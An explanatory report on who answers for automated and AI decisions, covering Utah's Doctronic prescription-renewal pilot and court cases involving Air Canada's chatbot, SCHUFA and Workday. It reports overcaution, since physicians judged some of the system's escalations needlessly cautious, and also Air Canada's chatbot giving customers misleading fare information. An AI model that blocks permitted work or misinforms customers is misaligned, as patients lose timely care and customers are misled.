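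Models tested on the benchmark also favoured some moral theories over others, particularly a form of utilitarianism and Kant's deontology. If a tool lets the agent choose which theories to apply, the agent may pick the ones it already favours.

The critics' argument is strongest against the ethics server, which has no weights or ranking that anyone could contest. It is weaker against GRACE when an entry is a fact that someone else can check, such as whether a message revealed a patient's location. When the entry is a judgement, such as whether harm is foreseeable, the procedure shows where the judgement was made but doesn't make it more accurate. Even then, a hospital that used GRACE would have to appoint a person or committee as moral advisor, and a patient's family could ask that advisor why reporting harm did or did not outrank the patient's wish.

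## Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

A hospital that encoded an ethical procedure would have to decide who is accountable for its rules. Utah officials have faced the same question about an AI system that already renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs the system under an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lets companies test AI products that existing rules would block, and its Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the rules for doctors and pharmacists.

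The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's system authorise prescription renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for Utah residents over a 12-month period. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the service began in December and charged $4 a renewal.

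### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The agreement sets out the following steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and checks that the name is hers.
3. The system looks up her record in Surescripts, a national network for prescription data. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
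4. The agent interviews her about why she takes the drug, whether it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and whether she has had the usual laboratory tests.
5. The system applies clinical guidelines. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to her pharmacy. Otherwise it escalates the case to a physician.
6. The pharmacist sees that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

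The patient can ask for a physician at any point. If the software cannot read the label or match the patient's name, it tells her it cannot help and gives her an email address for technical support.

Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes Doctronic's product as based on a large language model. The agreement does not specify which steps run as ordinary code, but the decisions themselves suggest a rough division:

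| Decision | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Is the drug eligible? | A fixed list of 192 entries |
| How long can the renewal last? | A fixed choice of 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Does the latest prescription match the bottle? | A comparison of two records |
| Does an answer describe a side effect? | The language model's reading |
| Is the patient's condition stable enough? | The language model's reading, guided by clinical guidelines |
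| Is the case too complex for the system? | "Predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement does not list |

Anyone can read the drug list and object to an entry before a patient uses the service, but the interview is harder to inspect in advance. For example, a man who takes amlodipine for high blood pressure might mention that his shoes feel tight. Swollen ankles are a common side effect of the drug, but the system will escalate his case only if the model identifies tight shoes as a possible sign of swelling.

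Doctronic also logs each decision and has a language model review every conversation. The log could later show whether the system asked the man about his ankles. The reviewing model can spot a clue that the system missed in the conversation, but not a fact that never came up.

### Three phases of physician review

The agreement reduces human review in stages. In phase one, licensed physicians check every decision for the first 250 patients before a renewal goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, they check every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

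Press accounts differ from the signed agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement counted 250 patients in total, but the state later changed it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

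The change matters because 250 patients across 192 drugs would average just over one patient per drug. Physicians might never have checked a renewal for some drugs before the system began sending them out without review. If the new groups are the nine classes in the published drug list, physicians will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every drug reaches phase two.

Even a review of 250 cases in one group can miss rare errors. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, because at that rate one in twenty sets of 250 cases would contain no dangerous renewals. Phase three would be a weak check on such errors, since even a 10% monthly sample would miss nine out of ten wrong renewals.

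The agreement requires Doctronic to report specific figures, including the share of requests approved and how often physicians agree with the system. It sets no pass mark for any of them, so the state can move the pilot forward or hold it back without being bound to a particular number.

### Results from the first five months

Doctronic based its proposal partly on its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The study tested advice on new complaints, so it provides little evidence about whether the system can detect when a long-standing prescription has become unsafe.

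The state published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report percentages from the state's data sheet but not the number of cases, which Fierce Healthcare describes as small. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests:

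| What happened | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| System recommended renewal, first physician wanted more information, second physician found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| System recommended renewal, neither physician found it appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| System escalated, physician agreed | 193 |
| System escalated, physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

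Press accounts give both 91% and 97% as the rate at which physicians agreed with recommended renewals. The first physician agreed in 91% of these cases (655 of 720). In the rest, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases (698 of 720).

The 91% figure is the better guide to how often one reviewing physician would have queried a renewal. For the 97% figure, only disputed renewals got a second review, so that review could only raise the approval rate. In phase two, all 720 renewals would go to the pharmacy before any physician saw them, including the 65 that the first physician queried.

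In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the Medical Licensing Board, Utah officials said that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. The published percentages don't show this, because the second physician apparently saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A fair comparison would have two physicians each judge every case without seeing the other's answers.

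The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which benefits when the pilot advances. They also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the interview missed a new illness, the physician could agree with the system and both be wrong. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, criticized the state early on for having no plans for an independent evaluation, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The state has since started one, and Mello is on its advisory group for AI in healthcare.

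Other evidence on safety is reassuring but limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence yet on benefits such as better access to medicines.

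Doctronic and the state seem to have different views of the escalations that physicians thought too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more requests. In its data sheet, the state described overcaution as welcome in a new system and added that officials weren't rushing to reduce it. Tuning would change the system that physicians had tested, so the earlier results might not apply to the new version.

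### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on physician licensing, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It also rejected the premise that renewals are routine. It argued that a physician who renews a drug should reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and benefit, because patients may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

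State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They pointed out that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. The interview covers what the board wanted a physician to assess, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if the system proved unsafe. The officials also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and objected that the board should have acted through a public meeting.

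Physicians review every renewal in phase one, which is a good reason not to suspend that phase. The board's argument applies mainly to phases two and three, when physicians no longer check first. If each renewal needs clinical judgement, the pilot has to show that the system can exercise that judgement with the facts it has. Officials and the board have since set up a joint working group.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) raised a similar objection in May. The consumer group said renewals often need individual judgement, for reasons including overdue laboratory work, new side effects and newly added medicines.

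### What a dispensing record leaves out

The state's AI office took up the missing facts in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. Surescripts can show which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but a doctor's electronic health record contains much that this record does not reliably include:

- laboratory results, such as creatinine, which indicates how well the kidneys work
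- blood pressure and heart rate
- diagnoses that the patient may not mention, such as kidney disease or pregnancy
- allergic reactions after a single dose
- notes from a hospital or specialist who stopped the drug or changed the dose

The last gap can make a correct record misleading. A specialist may tell a patient to stop a drug while the old prescription remains active, so the lookup in step 3 will find nothing wrong.

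The office chose to require Doctronic to recommend either obtaining the patient's health record or seeing the patient by video before any AI renewal, and to record the reason if the patient declined. The other two options it considered were to make one of these steps mandatory or to leave the agreement unchanged.

The office's main argument was that people already get renewals on limited information. Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records, telehealth doctors often lack a patient's history, and busy clinics approve refills from a queue. A strict requirement would also exclude many of the people the service is meant to help, since an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Going without medicine is also dangerous, and the office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines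 as prescribed.

The memorandum concedes that some of these comparisons are imperfect. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Doctronic's service also handles long-term conditions, for which past test results matter most.

The office replied that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept, because the same memorandum uses metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as an example of when creatinine results are relevant, and it requires laboratory results for several other listed drugs.

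For these riskier drugs, the office proposed more definite rules:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every refill, and escalate after any "yes"; require current laboratory results and regular physician visits |
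| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew a short course automatically; require physician visits for long-term prednisone |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

The questions about clotting drugs limit the language model's discretion, since a patient who answers "yes" to any of them must be referred to a physician. But the rule still depends on the patient's answers. Someone on apixaban who takes ibuprofen for a sore knee may not know that it increases the risk of bleeding, and may not think to mention it.

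The state has removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines. Its presentation to the board lists improved requirements for health records and a clarified process for certain drugs, but does not give the new wording.

### A kidney test that the system never saw

Ellen, an invented patient, is 66 and takes metformin for diabetes. Fourteen months ago, her estimated kidney filtration rate was a healthy 68. Last month she spent a night in hospital with a stomach infection, and a blood test showed the rate had fallen to 28. American prescribing information rules out metformin below 30, because the drug can build up and, in rare cases, cause a life-threatening excess of acid in the blood. The hospital sent the result to her family doctor, who has retired, and nobody told Ellen about it.

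Ellen asks Doctronic for a 90-day renewal. The identity check and the photograph are in order. Surescripts shows the same dose as the bottle because no doctor has changed the prescription, and metformin is on the list. In the interview she truthfully says that she feels well again and had blood taken last month.

The outcome now depends on the follow-up question. The agreement requires the system to ask about the "completion" of appropriate tests, which Ellen can confirm. If the model asks for the kidney result, she will have to say she doesn't know, and the system should escalate. If the model accepts that she had the test, it may recommend the renewal.

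In phase one, the reviewing physician might ask for the result, as some reviewers did in the first five months, but a physician who trusted the summary could approve the renewal without it. In phase two, the pharmacy would receive the renewal before any physician reviewed it. The pharmacist would see an ordinary dose of a common drug, and Ellen might take the drug for weeks before a reviewer noticed the gap.

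In this case, Surescripts returned a correct record and the drug list worked as written, so a check for silent tool faults would find nothing. The decisive fact was in a hospital's files, which nobody had connected to the system.

Under the memorandum's preferred option, Doctronic would recommend that Ellen share her health record or have a free video appointment. If she agreed and the hospital took part in the exchange network, her kidney result could reach the system in time, but if she declined, the renewal could go ahead without it. A fixed rule that blocked automatic renewal of metformin without a recent kidney result above a set limit would protect her better. The office proposed something similar for clotting drugs but not for metformin.

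A doctor working through a queue of refill requests could also miss Ellen's result. If the system had refused her request, she might have run out of metformin while waiting months for a new doctor. The best response would have been to escalate her request quickly to someone who could find the result and choose another drug.

### Who could have to answer to Ellen

If the renewal harmed Ellen, she could put questions to several parties:

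| Party | What she could ask | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Why the system did not ask for the kidney result | A claim for compensation, or removal from the pilot |
| The physician named on the prescription | Whether anyone with medical training considered her case | A malpractice claim, but perhaps no action against the licence |
| The physician who reviewed it, in phase one | Why the summary seemed sufficient | A malpractice claim and possibly licensing action |
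| The hospital | Why nobody told her about the result | A complaint or a claim |
| The state's AI office | Why metformin was on the list without a kidney test | Changes to the agreement, and questions from legislators |

Doctronic is the most obvious party to hold accountable. It built and runs the system, so it is both tool supplier and deployer, and the agreement makes it fully responsible for monitoring and operation. It must also report any harm it learns of to the state. But Doctronic might never learn that Ellen fell ill, and the agreement does not require it to tell the original prescriber about a renewal.

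The named physician's accountability is less clear than the state suggests. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes an "accountable practitioner behind every order" and says that licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged. But under the agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce certain conduct rules against a Doctronic provider whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. Ellen could still sue the physician named on her bottle, but the division would not discipline that physician for breaking those rules.

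This waiver appears not to protect a physician who reviewed her case, since that physician did more than allow the use of their name. Professional accountability is therefore clearest in phase one and weakens as the system becomes more independent.

The agreement explicitly preserves patients' legal remedies, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient's fees would exceed $200 only after more than 50 renewals in six months.

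In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting AI renewals from the other two terms. State officials later told the board that updates to the terms would clarify liability. The office now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either have malpractice cover for AI or self-insure.

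### Legion Health and the later pilots

Utah reached a second agreement, with Legion Health, in spring 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (8 April 2026). The system renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person.

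The Utah Department of Commerce emphasises that Legion's agreement waives some licensing enforcement but no liability towards a patient who is harmed. Doctronic's agreement does the same. The important difference is that only Legion has to meet a numerical threshold. Physicians must agree with its system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000.

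Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall well short of the first threshold. The comparison is rough, because Doctronic handles a far wider range of drugs and the two programmes may count requests for more information differently. A published threshold still gives the licensing board a definite standard to hold officials to if they let a system advance too early.

A third company, August AI, has since joined the renewal pilots. The state has also approved a system from Nolla Health that goes beyond renewing a doctor's prescription: it diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams. Two independent physicians must approve each of its early prescriptions. The system can advance to the next stage only if there is at least 95% agreement and it has missed no "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that must block the prescription. After a severe adverse event, the company must notify the state within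 24 hours and return to full physician review.

These conditions are stricter than those that Doctronic signed, which suggests that officials learned from the first pilot. But officials are also letting AI do more. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Mello warned that once people accept a system, its vendor may extend it with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Doctronic's founders hope to add injectable drugs to their list if the system proves safe.

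### Where the pilot stands

Doctronic was still in phase one when the state published the five-month results. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, revised after the changes to the drug list, reports no move to phase two and no findings from the independent evaluation. The office has to decide whether to extend Doctronic's first term, which ends in October 2026, but the page does not announce a decision.

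Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Utah's agreement can relax only Utah's rules, so a change in federal policy could still affect the service.

The state's documents do not mention a compensation claim over an AI renewal. This is weak evidence of safety because physicians still check every prescription and some harms could take months to appear. Within 30 days of the agreement's end, Doctronic must give the state a written report of any harm to users, complaints and legal action.

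## Who answers in law for an automated decision

Doctronic tried to rule out malpractice claims in its terms of service, but courts and legislators ultimately decide who is legally responsible for a company's software. Most of the systems they have dealt with so far are simpler than a language-model agent. Disputes in Canada, the European Union and the United States have tested the responsibility of the two parties an affected person is most likely to pursue: the deployer that dealt with her and the supplier whose tool produced the result.

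### The airline that disowned its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38 and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

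Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal considered whether the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that a loss followed.

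Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

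The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never filed a copy of them, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a clear written term could have protected it.

Small-claims rulings of this kind do not bind other courts. The ruling does not establish that the chatbot was a language model. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and it may have returned text that an employee had written. The difference matters because the test was whether the airline took reasonable care. A company can proofread a fixed reply, but it can only test and monitor a model that writes a new reply each time. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care but did not say how much care would have been enough. He had no reason to consider a supplier's liability, since the airline was the only defendant.

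### When a credit score is the decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that supplies credit scores. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

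The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A related article entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

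The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw a gap in this protection, as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), recounts. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its logic, and the lender could not explain it because SCHUFA had never disclosed it. The same gap could affect a customer if an agent refuses them based on an outside tool, because the agent never sees the tool's code.

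According to the National Law Review, the Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's defence in December 2023 and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the main reason, which is that companies could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them if the score were only a preparatory act.

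Legal responsibility extends to tool suppliers, but how far is uncertain. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the Court of Justice's ruling depended on a finding of fact. The Wiesbaden court had said that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice set no percentage, so a supplier whose customers overrule its score a third of the time could argue that those customers don't draw strongly on it. The Court of Justice also left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

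Article 22 also places duties on a supplier only if it is a controller, meaning an organisation that determines why and how to use personal data. SCHUFA held its own records and chose its own method. A company that only runs a calculation on a bank's instructions may be a processor, with fewer duties towards the person concerned.

In 2025 the same court ruled on what a person may learn about the logic of an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest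 in an explanation.

### Hiring software and the employers it works for

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that had rejected him. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and that every application failed. He submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggested to him that no person had read it.

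American discrimination law mostly binds employers, but the federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. An agent in this legal sense is someone to whom an employer has delegated one of its functions, whether or not a language model is involved. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that a software vendor is not an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be an agent, because its customers had allegedly delegated to its tools the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

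She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case. A vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. It appeared that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

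Lin also explained that the maker of spreadsheet software does not take part in the decision when an employer uses it to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty. Workday's software, by contrast, allegedly did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way". Under this reasoning, a supplier has a better defence if its tool only executes a customer's fixed rule than if the tool itself evaluates applicants.

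The order let Mobley continue with claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it screened applicants but was not shown to find them. At this stage she had to accept Mobley's factual allegations as true, so she ruled that a supplier could be liable on such facts without deciding whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

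In May 2025 Lin preliminarily approved a group claim against Workday for applicants over forty. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that this let the plaintiffs invite others to join, and that Workday could challenge the group after the exchange of evidence. According to HR Dive, she ruled in March 2026 that job applicants as well as employees may bring disparate-impact claims over age.

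In June 2026 she allowed claims under California's employment law, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also rejected the argument that Workday's liability must depend on its customers' liability, so an applicant would not first have to win against the employer. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, quote her conclusion that the company is "directly liable" for its own regulated activities on an employer's behalf.

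The plaintiffs asked for class status in September 2026. Their main argument, as lawyers explain on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, is that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it produces unequal results. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

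Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer chooses whether to enable them and how to configure them. It also argues that there is no evidence that any of the features scored most of the 15,000 people. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

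These are a defendant's arguments, and Bot Mutiny notes that the filings do not show whether the software scored any particular applicant. A rejected applicant normally cannot tell whether a tool assessed her, so even a strong legal claim against the supplier may depend on logs that the supplier or employer holds.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

These rulings assign responsibility after something goes wrong, whereas the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties in advance. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system. A bank that builds its own agent is both. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, decide eligibility for public benefits or screen job applicants.

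An encoded rule may not count as an AI system under the Act, which covers software that infers how to produce its output. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules people have defined, so a simple affordability calculator probably doesn't meet the definition. A language-model agent that calls the calculator is still an AI system, and some of the Act's duties extend to whoever supplies tools for the agent.

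| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, human oversight | Provider | A design that lets a person understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |
| Article 25, the supply chain | Provider and its suppliers | A written agreement on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply |
| Article 26, use | Deployer | Following the instructions, assigning trained people with authority to oversee the system, monitoring it, keeping logs and telling people that it is in use |
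| Article 86, explanation | Deployer | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 14 makes intervention possible but does not require a person to approve every decision. It does require that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency that Citron blamed for ineffective reviews in benefits offices. Their ability to resist it depends largely on the deployer, which must give them training, authority and support under Article 26.

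The duty to make a written agreement covers "tools, services, components, or processes" as well as AI models. This is the provision that most directly concerns the supplier of an encoded rule. A good agreement lets the provider find out which version of a rule the tool applies and get help when the tool fails. But the duty does not apply to suppliers that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. A deployer that buys a finished agent has no such agreement with the companies that supply the agent's tools. The article also does not give an affected person a claim against the supplier.

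Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation if a deployer relied on a listed high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects her and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

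The main high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties generally cover a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities face a separate deadline. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

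Regulators can fine companies that break the Act, but the Act itself does not entitle a person to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025.

### Software as a defective product

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), an injured person can get compensation by proving a defect, damage and a causal link between them, without having to prove that anyone was careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

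Suppose a clinic in the EU buys an agent that recommends drug doses, and the agent's dose calculator contains an outdated kidney limit. If a patient is injured as a result, she can sue the company that made the agent. She can also sue the maker of the calculator, because the directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the main manufacturer agreed to its inclusion. Each is liable for the full damages, which they can divide between themselves. The clinic made neither product, so it would not normally be liable under this directive, but it could still face an ordinary malpractice claim.

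Several rules help a patient who cannot inspect the software. Once she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the companies to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect that she has shown to be likely. A manufacturer also cannot defend itself by arguing that the product was sound when sold if the defect comes from the lack of a safety update within its control. This rule fits an outdated limit well, but the calculator's maker might reply that the limit is information rather than software. The new directive's preamble excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, and no court has applied that distinction to a tool's data table.

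The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone, so most wrong decisions by customer-service and eligibility agents are outside its scope.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and injured people will sue under that law. If a state misses the deadline, they may have to rely on its older product liability rules, because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. National laws can also differ on whether a manufacturer avoids liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

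### Canada's rules for federal departments

Canada's Treasury Board sets administrative rules for the federal government. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, most recently revised in June 2025, covers systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them. These include software that runs fixed rules, so a department cannot avoid the directive by arguing that an eligibility calculator is not AI.

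Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. Level I is for decisions whose effects are small and easy to reverse, and level IV is for those whose effects are very serious and irreversible. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

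The directive makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for meeting these requirements. The department must explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the result. It must also check that the data is accurate and up to date, and monitor outcomes after launch. If it buys proprietary software, it must keep the right to access and test that software. A department that followed these rules could not answer, as SCHUFA did, that the method is the supplier's secret.

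The directive creates no right to damages, and the government mostly enforces it internally. A person can still ask the Federal Court to review the decision itself. The directive does not cover private companies, so it did not apply to Air Canada's chatbot.

### A loan refused under last year's limit

In an invented example, a bank in the EU puts its own lending agent into service in January 2028. The agent calls an affordability tool from an outside supplier. The bank refuses a loan if a customer's total monthly repayments would exceed a set share of net income, which it raised from 30% to 35% in 2027. The supplier had agreed to keep the limit in the tool up to date but never entered the change.

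Jonas applies in March for a €9,000 loan to buy a car. He takes home €2,400 a month, and his monthly repayments would be €780, or 32.5% of his take-home pay.

| | Bank's current rule | Rule in the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 35% | 30% |
| Highest repayment for Jonas | €840 | €720 |
| Result for €780 | Affordable | Not affordable |

The agent enters all of Jonas's figures correctly, the tool returns "not affordable", and the agent refuses the loan without any employee seeing the case. He borrows from another lender at a higher rate, which will cost him €600 more over the life of the loan.

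His clearest rights are against the bank. The refusal was fully automated and significant, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If the bank relies on the exception for contracts, it must let him contest the refusal and get a person to intervene. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, adds a right to an explanation and a review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The bank cannot avoid these duties by saying that an employee looked at the result or by sending him to the supplier.

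A review will help only if the reviewer checks the limit instead of just rerunning the tool. Jonas has no reason to suspect the tool if the bank tells him only that he "did not pass the affordability check". If it tells him that his repayments would be 32.5% of his income against a limit of 30%, he or the reviewer can compare that limit with the bank's current policy. The 2025 ruling on credit assessments supports the fuller explanation under the GDPR. No court has decided whether the "main elements of the decision" in Article 86 include the exact limit, because the duties for high-risk systems are new.

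The AI Act would apply to the bank as both provider and deployer. The bank should have a written agreement specifying how the supplier updates the limit, and it should monitor the agent closely enough to notice a sudden mismatch with its policy. If the bank had launched the same agent in early 2027, these duties would not have applied then, and they might not have applied in March 2028 unless the bank had significantly changed the agent's design.

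Jonas's position against the supplier is much less certain. The agent follows the tool's result every time, so it seems to draw on that result even more strongly than the German lender drew on SCHUFA's scores. But SCHUFA produced a probability from its own records, while this supplier returns a pass or fail by applying the bank's rule to the bank's data. The Court of Justice has not decided whether such a result is a decision in its own right, and the supplier may be only a processor. Judge Lin's reasoning in *Mobley* would not help him much, even in an American court. The statutes in that case concern employment discrimination, and a tool that compares a ratio with a fixed limit is close to her spreadsheet example.

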